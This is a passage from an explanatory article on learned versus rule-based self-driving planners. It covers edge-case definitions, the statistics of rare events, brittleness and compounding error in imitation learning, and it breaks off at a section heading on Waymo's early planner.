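# Rare driving situations in learned and rule-based self-driving software

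## How self-driving software is built

Self-driving software turns readings from a car's sensors (cameras, and on many cars radar and laser scanners) into steering, braking and acceleration. For most of the technology's history, engineers wrote the decision-making code by hand, using conditions, searches and formulas. Neural networks, which learn from examples or from practice in a simulator, now do much of the decision-making. People still disagree about whether this change made cars less likely to fail in rare situations or mostly moved the failures elsewhere. The change affected fewer parts of the software than the labels "rule-based" and "learned" suggest.

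### The four jobs

Engineers usually divide the work into four jobs. Perception uses sensor readings to identify what is around the car, such as a van, a lane edge or a cyclist moving left. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning, done by a part of the software called the planner, chooses the car's path and speed. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) also describes a layer that locates the car on a detailed map, which does some of the work perception would otherwise have to do.

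Each of these parts can be hand-written code or a neural network. Prediction can be as crude as assuming that every car keeps its present speed and direction, or it can use a network trained on recorded traffic. Look (2026) compares hand-written planners with learned ones in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, using the crude assumption in one set of tests and a network's six-second forecasts in another. Control is much less debated. In Look's simulator tests, a learned planner and sixteen hand-written ones all output six points spaced half a second apart and pass them to the same controller.

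The phrase "rule-based" is misleading when applied to perception. Engineers used trained networks to recognise pedestrians in camera images well before they trusted networks to plan. Nebot and Berrio Perez, whose subtitle refers to a transition from "rule-based driving", note that any module of the classical design may contain machine learning. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the perception models in such systems as heavily dependent on data that people have labelled. A "rule-based" car can therefore hit a van because a neural network missed it. "Rule-based" and "learned" cars may use much the same perception network, and they differ mostly in prediction and planning.

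### A double-parked van, four ways

A delivery van is double-parked on a two-way street, blocking a car's lane. To pass it, the car must cross the centre line into the oncoming lane. A human driver slows down, works out that the van is not about to move, waits for a gap in traffic and passes it.

A modular system has separate parts that do separate jobs and pass on their results in a fixed format. Given a stopped van, for example, the perception part, probably a neural network, outputs a box labelled "van" with a position, a size and a speed of zero. If the system has a rule-based planner, the code from this point on is hand-written. Look splits a textbook planner into a stage that finds a path and a stage that decides how fast to follow the path and how far to depart from it. One path-finding method, hybrid A\*, searches over positions and headings, joining short arcs that a real car could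 drive and rejecting any arc on which the car's outline would touch an obstacle. The later stage typically gives each candidate movement penalties for discomfort, slowness, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and leaving the drivable area. It then picks the collision-free candidate with the lowest total penalty.

A rule also determines whether the van counts as an obstacle. Look's planners put a stationary vehicle on the search grid and bend the path around it, unless it is centred in and aligned with the car's lane. The path-finding stage ignores a vehicle in that position because it may only be waiting in traffic. This stage therefore finds a path around a van parked half across the lane, but if the van has stopped squarely in the lane, the second stage has to follow it, stop behind it or edge out.

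The centre line needs a rule too. Suppose engineers set a penalty of 40 points for crossing it and 5 points for each second at a standstill (the numbers are invented). A planner that plans three seconds ahead, as one of Look's does, compares 40 points for crossing with 15 for waiting, and waits. It gets the same result each time it repeats the calculation, so it would stay behind the van indefinitely. To prevent this, engineers have to write an exception that lowers the penalty for crossing if the vehicle ahead has not moved for a set number of seconds, no queue stands in front of it, and the oncoming lane is clear for a set distance. They can read, test and correct an exception like this, but they first have to anticipate the need for it.

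A modular system with a learned planner starts from the same box and the same forecasts, but a network produces the path. The planner has no written rule for stopped vans, so what the car does depends on how the network was trained. There are two main kinds of training.

Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output matches what human drivers did in recorded driving. If the recordings show many people passing double-parked vans, the network will tend to pass them too, accepting roughly the same gaps in oncoming traffic. It will also copy drivers who should have waited. Reinforcement learning has the network drive, generally in a simulator, and gives it a numerical reward for results such as progress along the route, with deductions for collisions. Over many attempts, the network shifts towards the behaviour that brought the most reward. Waiting behind the van brings none, so the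 network tries pulling out, and the deductions for simulated head-on collisions train it to wait when oncoming traffic is too close.

The training objective of learned planners does not explicitly encode traffic regulations, as Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrafficSignBench*, a simulator test of whether planners obey traffic signs. Their examples include PlanT-2, which imitates expert driving, and CaRL, which is trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for completing the route. PlanT-2 learns to respect a double line only to the extent that the drivers it copied did. Developers often use both kinds of training. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence in which imitation first produces software that drives competently in ordinary situations, and reinforcement learning then trains it on rare and dangerous ones, many of them synthetic.

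Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. It differs from a modular system mainly in what information can pass between its parts. Kapse notes that an ordinary object detector outputs only a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene. A human driver sees the van's hazard lights, its open rear door and the courier walking off with a parcel, and concludes that the van is staying put. A modular system loses those cues unless someone defined a field for them. In an end-to-end system, the training signal runs back from the final driving output through the entire network, so the visual layers can learn to detect such cues if doing so improves the driving. It is hard to check from outside whether a particular network has learned this.

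The term "end-to-end" covers a wide range of systems, though. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a network that takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command and directly outputs an action. At the other end of the range is UniAD, a research system with recognisable parts for tracking vehicles, mapping the road, forecasting movement and planning. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both as end-to-end. Under its definition, a system can have plenty of internal structure as long as the learned parts serve the final driving plan. An engineer who inspects an end-to-end system may well find a list of vehicles that includes the van.

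In a hybrid system, learned and hand-written parts both affect the final decision. A network might propose pulling out around the van, and a written check might then reject any path that comes too close to an oncoming car or crosses a double line. Smirnova and colleagues built such hybrids from existing planners without changing the network. They added written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, that apply only in the stretch of road a sign governs. A written check brings back the problem of exceptions, because a flat ban on crossing the line leaves the car stuck behind the van however well the network has learned to pass.

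These categories overlap. UniAD, a standard example of end-to-end driving, is strictly speaking also a hybrid, because it finishes with an optimisation step that moves the planned points away from space it predicts will be occupied.

### Who drives, and who helps

Companies and regulators describe who has to watch the road, which none of the four designs determines, using the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually cited by its number, J3016. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises throughout, watching the road and responding to whatever the system does not handle. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving inside a set domain and handles its own failures, so nobody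 needs to stand by.

The levels describe how the designers divided the roles, not how well the software drives or whether its planner is learned. An end-to-end network can run in a supervised Level 2 car or an empty Level 4 one. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the industry label "L2++" for supervised systems that do nearly all of the driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, had already rejected such labels in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021): "There are no in-betweens!" She reasoned that a person who must keep paying attention is still driving.

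A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions for which engineers designed it. One example in J3016 is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A car can still meet situations it can't handle within its domain. In another of the standard's examples, a Level 4 vehicle comes to unannounced roadworks within its domain and can't find a way through. A double-parked van on a city street could easily leave a robotaxi in the same position.

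A driverless car that cannot or should not continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. This may mean pulling onto the shoulder or only stopping in the current lane. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an objection to this broad definition. For example, a collision with a deer might knock out a car's sensors, so that the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear and stops in a live traffic lane. That may be the best the system can do, even though the car still works and there is a shoulder. If any stopped state a system can reach counts as a minimal risk condition, every system that can stop will achieve one, and there is no longer a boundary between Level 3 and Level 4. The proposed remedy is to separate the condition a system can attain from the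 condition people should expect of it, given the vehicle and the road. J3016 does not make this distinction, so readers of a report that a car "achieved a minimal risk condition" cannot tell whether it stopped in a sensible place.

Stopping is often unnecessary, because a person elsewhere can help. Wendling explained the two forms of help with an example almost the same as the van case, in which a driverless vehicle must cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked one and signals the operations centre. In remote driving, the person there steers the vehicle around using its cameras and a joystick, and Wendling classes the vehicle as Level 3. In remote assistance, the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, so Wendling classes it as Level 4. A remote driver can still move a Level 4 vehicle in some situations. In one of J3016's examples, a campus delivery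 vehicle parks itself after a fault, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard.

Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who steers and brakes. A remote assistant who tells the car to cross the centre line does neither, but has arguably made the hardest decision in the manoeuvre. California, where many of these cars operate, makes the same distinction in the January draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which also lets an assistant prompt a car to seek a minimal risk condition. The state approved its new rules on 28 April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

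### History: from textbook planners to learned ones

Learned driving is older than most of the hand-written systems it is now replacing. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network, steered a vehicle along roads. According to Kapse, its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32, connected to the steering output by a single hidden layer of 29 units. It could do little more than follow a road. Modular systems with hand-written planners then dominated for over two decades. Kapse attributes the slow progress of the end-to-end approach in those years to limited results and limited interest.

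Interest returned in 2016, when the chipmaker NVIDIA showed that a much larger network trained on human driving could steer a real car from camera images. Guan and colleagues describe the problems researchers then had to fix. The correct direction at a junction depends on the route, which the image doesn't show, so researchers began to give the network a navigation command along with the image. Small departures from the human driver's path also put the network in situations that were rare in its training data, and its errors compounded. To address this, ChauffeurNet, a learned planner, was trained on recordings with artificial disturbances added, which gave it examples of recovery. UniAD later trained perception, prediction and planning together toward one goal, and in 2024 Tesla brought an end-to-end network to its customers' cars. By 2026 Look could describe hand-written planners as "widely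 treated as a thing of the past", in a paper written to test whether that view was justified.

Most of what is known at this level of detail comes from open research, because companies disclose little about the software in their cars. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who view Tesla favourably, write only that its latest software "potentially" contains a mixture of models. Claims about the internal design of a company's planner rest largely on the company's announcements and on inference from how its cars behave.

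## What counts as an edge case, and what would count as less brittleness

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's planner, so they judge it by how its cars behave, especially in unusual situations. Companies, journalists and researchers call these situations "edge cases" but do not agree on what the term means. The review *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reports that no unified definition exists. It also reports that ISO 21448, an industry standard on hazards that can arise even when no equipment is faulty, does not define the term numerically.

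### Four properties under one name

People use "edge case" to mean some mixture of rare per mile, hard to handle, unanticipated by the designers, and absent from the training data. These properties often occur together but don't have to, so two people arguing about whether something "was an edge case" may have different ones in mind.

In nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded driving, day scenes outnumber night scenes by about seven to one. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) therefore counts night driving as part of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up much of the difficulty of driving. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) uses the same ratio, yet classes night driving as common but hard.

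Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, define rarity much more strictly in *WOD-E2E*. They ran automatic filters over 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs. The filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the driving, or about one mile in 3,100. But most of the filters search for kinds of event that were already named, such as roadworks, debris and cars cutting in, so the 0.03% doesn't measure how much of driving is unanticipated.

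In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. By "rare" they mean that it happens often enough to cause problems for a full-scale fleet but is missing from the design. They distinguish it from a corner case, which is a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A corner case is also an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination has some new effect on the system. Because their definition depends mainly on whether engineers anticipated the situation, an edge case stops being one once engineers have found and handled it.

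In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has since redefined an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common people think it is. This definition prevents a company from excusing a failure by calling the situation rare. But it doesn't fit hand-written planners well, because they have no training data. Koopman also holds that any mistake by a car with working equipment means, by definition, that the car has met an edge case, so calling something an edge case doesn't explain why the car failed.

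A stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out clearly has some of the four properties but not others. It is rare per mile, although a large city fleet will meet one on any school day. Designers can anticipate it, because US traffic law tells drivers what to do. It is easy for a person and harder for software, because the stop sign means "stay stopped" when it is extended from the bus and nothing when it is folded back. Only the company developing the software can check whether its training data contain enough examples. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Waymo's trouble with school buses isn't classed as an edge case, because such encounters are relatively common. Koopman defines the term differently, and by that definition it is one.

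Another car might hit a pedestrian and throw them into the robotaxi's lane. This is rare and hard to handle, and recorded driving probably contains few examples. It happened to a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that company staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. Whether designers could have anticipated the event depends on how broadly they describe it. Few people would write a test for this exact chain of events, but any list of tests should include a person suddenly entering the lane from the side.

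For comparing software, the most useful definition of an edge case is a driving situation that is rare per mile and that the system was not built, trained or tested well enough to handle reliably. By this definition, the school bus is an edge case for one company's software and not for another's, and calling it one describes a weakness in the software without excusing it.

### The mathematics of the long tail

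How far can testing shrink the set of situations nobody has prepared for? Suppose each type of situation i turns up at random at a steady rate of λᵢ per mile. The chance that a fleet has not met type i after N miles is e^(−λᵢN). Each type contributes its rate λᵢ multiplied by that chance, so the expected rate of events of types still unseen is

U(N) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢN)

One imaginary road network has 1,000 types of rare event, each occurring once per million miles. Another has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A car on either network meets a rare event about once per 1,000 miles, so a test driver would notice no difference at first. The table gives the share of that rate that still comes from unseen types.

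| Miles driven | 1,000 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 37% |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 0.005% |

Suppose that after 10 million miles, engineers perfectly fix how the car handles every type of event it has met so far. If there are 1,000 types, the car now meets an event it isn't prepared for about once in 22 million miles. If there are 100,000 types, the engineers have fixed about 9,500 of them, and the car still meets an event it isn't prepared for every 1,105 miles.

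Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, made this argument with larger numbers. In both of his cases, a fleet starts with one unsafe surprise per million miles and drives a billion test miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appears about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, only 1% of them appear, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) uses this heavy-tail argument against "drive/fail/fix" development, in which engineers drive, wait for a failure and repair it. The argument applies to both hand-written and learned planners, since nobody can write a rule or collect training examples for a situation they have not thought of or met.

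It is less certain whether real roads have such a heavy tail. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one heavy-tailed curve to driving data from several continents, but that curve describes how drivers behave, not how many kinds of situation exist.

The length of the tail also depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI systems generally, offers a practical rule that a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. Under this rule, the number of types depends partly on the software. If one round of training on flooded roads also improved driving through snow and mud, the three would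 count as one type. Much of the dispute over learned planners is about how often they generalise like this.

Engineers can estimate the unseen rate without knowing the full list of types by counting the types that have appeared exactly once and dividing by the miles driven. In the example with 100,000 types, about 9,050 would have appeared exactly once after 10 million miles, which gives 0.0009 per mile, the same as U(N). This is the Good–Turing estimate, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) traces to a 1953 paper and applies to deployed machine learning. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) says in everyday terms that if surprises have become infrequent, they will probably stay infrequent for a while, provided somebody is really looking. Li and colleagues prove that, for an unchanging system and an unchanging mix of tasks, the chance of a new kind of failure never rises as testing goes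 on. They also note that no fixed number of tests can guarantee a low chance in advance, because a heavy enough tail would keep it near 1.

A test fleet can rule out only fairly frequent types of situation. After 10 million miles, it has a 95% chance of having met any given type that occurs at least three times per 10 million miles, but the chance falls quickly for rarer types. Under a similar limit in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), a data set of a given size can be called complete only for categories above a chosen frequency. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that collecting the rest gets steadily more expensive because each extra hour of driving mostly records more of the common scenes.

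The same formula explains why a growing fleet can have more strange incidents while its software improves. In the example with 100,000 types, if engineers fix every type the fleet meets in its first 10 million miles, the rate per mile of events the software is not prepared for falls by 10%. If the fleet then drives 100 million miles, it will meet about 57,000 new types, six times as many as in the first period. A run of odd news stories is therefore compatible with a falling rate per mile, and we can learn little from it without dividing the number of incidents by the distance driven.

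Real events also come in clusters, which the formula does not account for. Koopman, Kane and Black list extreme weather, clock changes and Halloween costumes as triggers that can affect many cars at once. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymo cars stalled after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, even though the company had claimed 100 million driverless miles by that July. No one could have predicted this from the average rate, and engineers had no time to fix the problem between the first stall and the last.

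### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) attribute the problem to the rarity of dangerous events rather than the shape of the tail. They think these events are so rare, among so many varying conditions, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. This hampers a network even when developers know exactly which events it should learn.

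Liu and Feng's argument concerns how networks train. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's parameters should change to do better on each one (the example's gradient), and averages these changes. The average is a noisy estimate of the best change over all driving. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients of ordinary examples average to zero, so these examples only add noise. They compare the usual estimate with one that sets every ordinary example's contribution to zero. Both are correct on average, but if gradients are about as large in ordinary examples as in dangerous ones, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/p times greater, where p is the share of dangerous examples.

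If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6, and the variance is at least a million times greater. Averaging over more examples reduces variance in proportion, so the usual method would need a million times as many for the same precision. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which sounds worse than it is because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Halving the frequency of dangerous examples at least doubles the variance ratio. They add that the imbalance in driving data often exceeds a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods handle less than a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

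The theorem's weak point is its assumption that ordinary driving contributes nothing. Liu and Feng make this assumption to simplify the theorem and say the effect still holds if the contribution is very small. For a planner that imitates people, it may not be small, since ordinary driving teaches how quickly a car stops and how wide a gap it needs, and both matter in an emergency. The theorem probably describes a bad case better than a typical one. Their proposed remedies are also meant to avoid the theorem's conditions: training more on rare events, building networks that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous events from arising, for instance with mathematical safety checks.

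An engineer who has seen one flooded road can write a rule about floods for a hand-written planner, without the thousands of examples a learned planner might need. The rule may still be a poor one, and both kinds of planner face Koopman's problem of situations nobody has seen.

### Brittleness and graceful degradation

Brittleness concerns what a car does when it meets something it isn't ready for, not how often that happens. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines it as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. Engineers usually call the opposite graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually and the system stays manageable.

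Light haze is a good test of brittleness. Koopman, Kane and Black mention that it can defeat perception without looking remarkable to a human. As the haze thickens, a car that degrades gracefully detects pedestrians less reliably but slows down and leaves more room, while a brittle car drives at its usual speed until it fails to detect someone.

Software can meet edge cases less often and still be more brittle. Suppose one car encounters a situation it can't handle every 10,000 miles, then slows down and gets help, while another encounters one every 100,000 miles but continues at full speed. The second car may well be more dangerous, even though it has a tenth as many edge cases. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether software can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Koopman regards this as an unsolved problem because machine learning tends to be over-confident in such situations.

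Woods wants systems to do more than fail gently. His term "graceful extensibility" means that a system can go beyond its usual limits by drawing on new resources, as a hospital emergency department does when many casualties arrive at once. A robotaxi that calls a remote assistant does something similar, provided it calls in time and someone is free to answer.

Self-driving cars usually stop as a fallback, but stopping can itself cause harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a car which immobilises itself to avoid a crash can hold up emergency vehicles. The car's own record then shows no crash, even though harm happens elsewhere. The terms for how a system responds to faults are also often unclear. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that recent work on automated driving widely used terms such as "fail-safe"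 and "fail-degraded" without defining them.

### Reduced or relocated

Brittleness is *reduced* if failures become less frequent or less severe for the same exposure, with no offsetting increase elsewhere. It is *relocated* if failures decrease in one class of situation or part of the system but increase in another, or if they shift from the system to people.

"The same exposure" means the same miles in the same mix of places, weather and traffic. Suspending service in storms may be wise, and a company that does so will have fewer failures in storms, but this doesn't make its software less brittle.

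For a fixed mix of situations, risk per mile is the sum of the risks from each class of situation. The risk from a class is how often the car meets it, multiplied by the car's chance of failing there and by the harm a failure does. Suppose old software fails ten times per million miles at stopped vehicles and twice at flooded roads (the numbers are invented, and the failures are equally harmful). If new software fails three times at stopped vehicles and nine times at flooded roads, the total is still twelve, and the brittleness has only moved. If it fails three times and four times, the total falls to seven, so brittleness has been reduced even though failures at flooded roads have doubled. Most real changes will probably also lower the total while increasing failures in some classes.

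In a paper on what an acceptably safe vehicle must achieve, Koopman and Widen argue that lower net risk is not enough if the technology transfers risk onto vulnerable groups. Pedestrians would have reason to object to a car that halved injuries to its passengers but increased injuries to people on foot, even if total injuries fell.

There is a theoretical reason to expect brittleness to relocate. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe systems that designers or evolution have tuned to perform well under known hazards. These systems withstand those hazards but are hypersensitive to unforeseen ones. In the standard illustration, a forest manager places firebreaks where sparks usually fall and gets excellent yields until the sparks start falling elsewhere. Newman, Girvan and Farmer, in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, reply that this fragility comes from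 maximising average yield, and that a manager who also tries to avoid total ruin gets a more robust forest. These models of idealised forests establish only that relocation has a plausible mechanism and that designers can resist it. Four sources of evidence bear on whether it has happened in cars.

A planner that brakes sooner for objects it detects with low confidence may hit fewer pedestrians but also brake for shadows. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that US regulators told Tesla in 2022 that they had received 758 complaints of this "phantom braking". The article calls the cause a mystery, so the complaints don't prove that reducing one kind of failure caused the other. Better evidence would come from running the old and new software through the same closed-loop tests, where the car's actions affect what happens next, and counting failures in each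 class of situation. The tests must include classes that the developers were not trying to improve. If failures fall in the targeted classes and hold steady in the others, that supports the claim that the new software is less brittle.

A new planner may shift failures to other parts of the software. If it relies more on its inputs, a missed van that once caused a cautious stop may now cause a crash. In a modular system, investigators can give the planner perfect information about its surroundings and see which failures remain, then restore the real perception system and see which return. If failures had shifted, planning errors would fall while failures that start in perception or prediction would rise. An end-to-end system may have no clear boundary at which to make this swap, so investigators would have to rely on evidence about the whole car.

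To show a lasting reduction in brittleness, a developer would have to rerun the old cases on each new software version and find that earlier fixes still hold. Retraining a network on a new problem can worsen its handling of old ones, because the same parameters serve both. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studies this effect, which researchers call forgetting. It scores driving images by how seldom their contents occur and sends the rarest 1.25%, about 2,500 images, to human reviewers. Hand-written exceptions can also interfere with one another. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update may invalidate the experience gathered before it, which also undermines the result that the chance of an unseen failure never rises. A failure that returns after an announced fix is evidence against a lasting reduction, though outsiders may be unable to tell whether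 the fix stopped working or never worked.

A software failure can become a problem for a supervising driver, a remote assistant, a fire crew behind a stalled car or a pedestrian who has to jump clear. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that sent a query to a remote assistant in January 2026 about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "no", and the robotaxi drove past the bus. A test for less brittleness should therefore count takeovers, help requests, human errors and blocked roads per mile, as well as crashes. If a company's crash rate halves while its cars request help twice as often, the crash rate alone doesn't show whether the software improved or the staff made more of the driving decisions.

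## The argument that learning handles rare situations better than rules

The case for learned planners rests largely on an argument about rare situations. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. There are too many kinds of rare situation for engineers to write a rule for each.
2. Most rare situations share structure with common ones. Few drivers have met a sofa in the road, but they slow down, look for a gap and go around it, much as they would with a parked car.
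3. A network trained on enough driving learns this structure, so it copes with many situations that are missing from its training data.
4. A large fleet eventually meets the situations the network can't handle, and supplies examples of them for training.
5. Testing finds most of the failures that remain, and further training corrects them.

The argument's conclusion is that learned planners are less brittle than rule-based ones. This is a comparison, so it can be true even if learned planners sometimes fail. A weakness of learned planners is evidence against it only in situations where hand-written code would do better.

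Developers of learned driving have published parts of this argument. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, a paper partly from the Toyota Research Institute, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called it "unrealistic" to model every possible scenario explicitly. They hoped that imitation could instead draw on large fleets of human-driven cars. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), who described Waymo's early learned planner in *ChauffeurNet*, began by observing that people already drive well and so are worth copying. Both groups then found that plain copying failed, and much of this section draws on their attempts to explain why.

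### Are there too many situations to write rules for?

Rules fail in several ways, and learning doesn't prevent all of these failures. Sometimes no rule applies, as when a lorry spills gravel across the lane and engineers have written code only for vehicles, pedestrians and road edges. The planner will then treat the gravel as open road or as a solid obstacle, depending on a default chosen for other situations.

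A rule can also apply when it shouldn't. The exception described earlier lets the car cross the centre line to pass a vehicle that seems to be parked. A van that has stopped for a slow pedestrian can meet all the conditions for this exception, and the car could then pull out just as the pedestrian steps out from in front of the van.

Thresholds often depend on unstated assumptions. Codevilla and colleagues wrote a rule-based driver for their simulator to produce training examples. It slows down once a pedestrian is less than 15 metres away and stops fully once the pedestrian is within 5 metres. On straight roads it drives at 35 km/h, and at that speed a car can stop in 15 metres with moderate braking. At 70 km/h it would have to brake at about 12.6 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage, so the rule works only if the car is driving slowly enough. The driver also doesn't react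 at all to a pedestrian 15.1 metres away.

Two sensible rules can conflict. One might require a gap of 1.5 metres to any cyclist, and another might forbid crossing a solid line. In a narrow lane, the car can't pass a cyclist without breaking one of them. If both rules are absolute, the car has to follow at the cyclist's speed. If breaking a rule only adds a penalty, the car's choice depends on weights that engineers probably tuned on other situations.

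A correct rule can also receive false information. Codevilla and colleagues pointed out that systems with a separate perception stage can't recover from an object that the stage missed. The best hand-written planner in Look's tests left its route more often in turns than the learned planner did, because the perception network's road map often lacked the branch the route took. Replacing only the planner would not fix most errors of this kind.

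The premise mainly concerns the first kind of failure, where nobody wrote a rule, and it is overstated there. Planners based on search and optimisation don't need a rule for each kind of object. Hybrid A\*, the path search introduced earlier, needs data on which parts of the road are occupied, and a sofa, a van and a fallen tree all block the search in the same way. For moving objects, Look's planners compare the car's planned position with the object's forecast position at each moment. One of them, the dynamic window approach, discards every arc on which the car could no longer stop before an obstacle. Look found that the best of these planners hit a standing car in 13 of 80 simulated scenarios, while the learned planner, using the same perception, hit it in 31.

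General search still depends on the forecasts and cost function it is given. Look found no gain against cars that steered straight at the test car, because the forecasts didn't anticipate the turn. Search also accounts for only the driving conventions included in its cost function. In another of Look's simulators, it produced paths that were geometrically sound but illegally cut corners through the oncoming lane.

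Geometry covers a large share of obstacles, but conventions are harder to cover. Some are easy to list. Smirnova and colleagues wrote automatic checks for 34 traffic signs, each a small piece of code. It is much harder to list the reasons a van might have stopped, or what a wave from another driver means at a blocked junction. The first premise seems true of situations like these, but they are only some of the rare situations.

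### Does copying teach the shared structure?

The second premise is plausible for physical obstacles but weaker for conventions. A school bus looks much the same whether its stop arm is out or folded, so a network trained mostly on buses it was allowed to pass can fail to stop for one with its arm out.

Even where situations share structure, a network may not learn it. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their network reacted better to cars of common models and colours than to unusual ones, whereas a person who has learned to brake for a white saloon also brakes for an orange one. The researchers' simulator had only a few kilometres of road and a limited set of vehicles, so a network trained on more varied data might not have this weakness. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network groups situations as people do.

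Imitation learning has a further problem because a planner's output moves the car and so changes what the cameras see next. When a network sorts photographs, a wrong label on one has no effect on the next. But if a planner steers slightly too far left, the next image is taken from slightly too far left, a position that careful human drivers rarely recorded. The network is now a little outside its training data, where it tends to make larger errors, which take it further outside. Researchers call the mismatch between training and driving *distribution shift*, and the growth of the errors *compounding error*.

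Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Call the driver whom the network copies the expert, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. Let ε be the network's average chance of a mistake per decision, measured in the situations the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad), and J is the expected total cost of the drive. Then

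J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One T in this formula comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps the mistake can spoil. In the worst case, the network never recovers, so every step after the first mistake is bad.

A planner that errs only once in 10,000 decisions on recorded driving, an accuracy of 99.99%, can still drive quite badly. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and every decision after its first mistake is also bad. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions, so the chance of any mistake is about 6%. If mistakes are equally likely at every decision, a drive with a mistake has on average about 300 bad decisions, or half a minute of bad driving, and the average over all drives is about 18 bad decisions. If the same 6% chance falls entirely on the first decision, the average is 0.06 × 600 = 36, which is exactly T²ε.

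A network can also learn from its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method for this called DAgger. Engineers train a network on an expert's driving. They then let the network drive and record the situations it gets into, and the expert marks what he or she would have done in each. They add these examples to the old ones, train again on everything and repeat. The network now has examples of being too far left, together with the steering that brings the car back.

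If ε is the error rate in the situations the network itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example above, if a mistake adds one bad step, this bound is 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 steps instead of 36. For a two-minute drive, it rises to 0.12, while the earlier bound rises to 144.

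How much the method helps in rare situations depends heavily on u. An expert can correct a drift of 20 centimetres within a second or two, so u is small. But once the car has pulled out in front of an oncoming lorry, even an excellent driver may be unable to undo the mistake. Ross and colleagues note that u can be as large as T, in which case training on the network's own states has no advantage. The method helps most when there is time to correct an error, and many dangerous edge cases don't allow that time.

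### How Waymo's early planner learned to recover

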